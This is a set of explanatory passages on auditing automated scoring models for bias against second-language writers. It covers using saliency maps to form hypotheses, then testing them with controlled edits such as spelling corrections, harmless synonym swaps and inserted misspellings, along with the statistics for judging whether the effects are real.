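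This is a real risk because the system was worst at labelling partial paraphrases. The best version's labels agreed well with human labels overall (QWK between 0.72 and 0.90), but its F1 score for the "partial" label was only 0.2 to 0.26. An answer that explains evaporation without using the word could easily fall into this category. Checking the labels by group takes time. The human annotators each needed about three hours for 150 labels, so one person would need about 60 hours to label 200 answers for 15 statements.

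The auditor can also correct the grammar in answers whose meaning is clear and run the labelling step again. If many labels change from partial to direct, the grammar was affecting the labels, and the auditor can use the weights to calculate exactly how many points the answers lost as a result.

### From a suspicious feature to a test

For an ordinary scoring model, saliency can suggest a hypothesis to test by editing responses. Suppose an auditor has 2,000 answers to a science question and computes saliency for half of them. The saliency of misspellings adds up to an average of −0.12 points per answer for second-language writers and −0.03 for native speakers. Correcting the misspellings should then raise the two groups' scores by an average of about 0.12 and 0.03 points. The auditor can write down this prediction before testing it on the other half.

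The test needs two versions of every answer, one with the spelling corrected and one with a harmless change, such as replacing a correctly spelled word with an equally common synonym. If correcting the spelling raises second-language writers' scores by 0.11 points and the harmless change makes no difference, then spelling errors lower the model's scores. With 300 answers, and effects that vary between answers with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the standard error is 0.02 points, so a 0.11-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Raters who score only the science, without knowing which version they have, can confirm that the corrections left the content unchanged.

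If correcting the spelling doesn't change the score, contrary to the prediction, the saliency values may have been wrong, or another feature, such as grammar errors, may trigger the same penalty. Correcting spelling and grammar together would distinguish these cases. If an edit changes the score even though saliency was near zero, the reason may again be redundancy, or the saliency method may have spread the effect over so many tokens that none stood out.

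Saliency is useful here mainly because it narrows the search. Testing each of 47 words in 1,000 essays takes 47,000 additional runs, and testing combinations of words takes far more. Gradients give a rough ranking with one backward pass per essay. But a search based only on saliency will miss the effects of length and of missing articles and keywords. An auditor should also test features that language teachers and the writers themselves consider typical of a group's writing, even if the saliency maps don't highlight them.

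Edits can also test something saliency left open, whether a model penalizes second-language writers more for the same mistake or penalizes any error more when the essay contains others. The auditor can insert either "temperatur", the German spelling, or "temprature", a slip that native speakers also make, into essays with and without other errors. If both lower the score by 0.10 points in clean essays and by 0.25 in essays with other errors, the model generally penalizes errors more when they occur together. If "temperatur" lowers the score by 0.25 points and "temprature" by 0.10 in the same essays, the model reacts to something specific to the German spelling. The effects of a single pair could differ for trivial reasons, such as how the encoder splits the words into tokens, so the test needs several dozen pairs.
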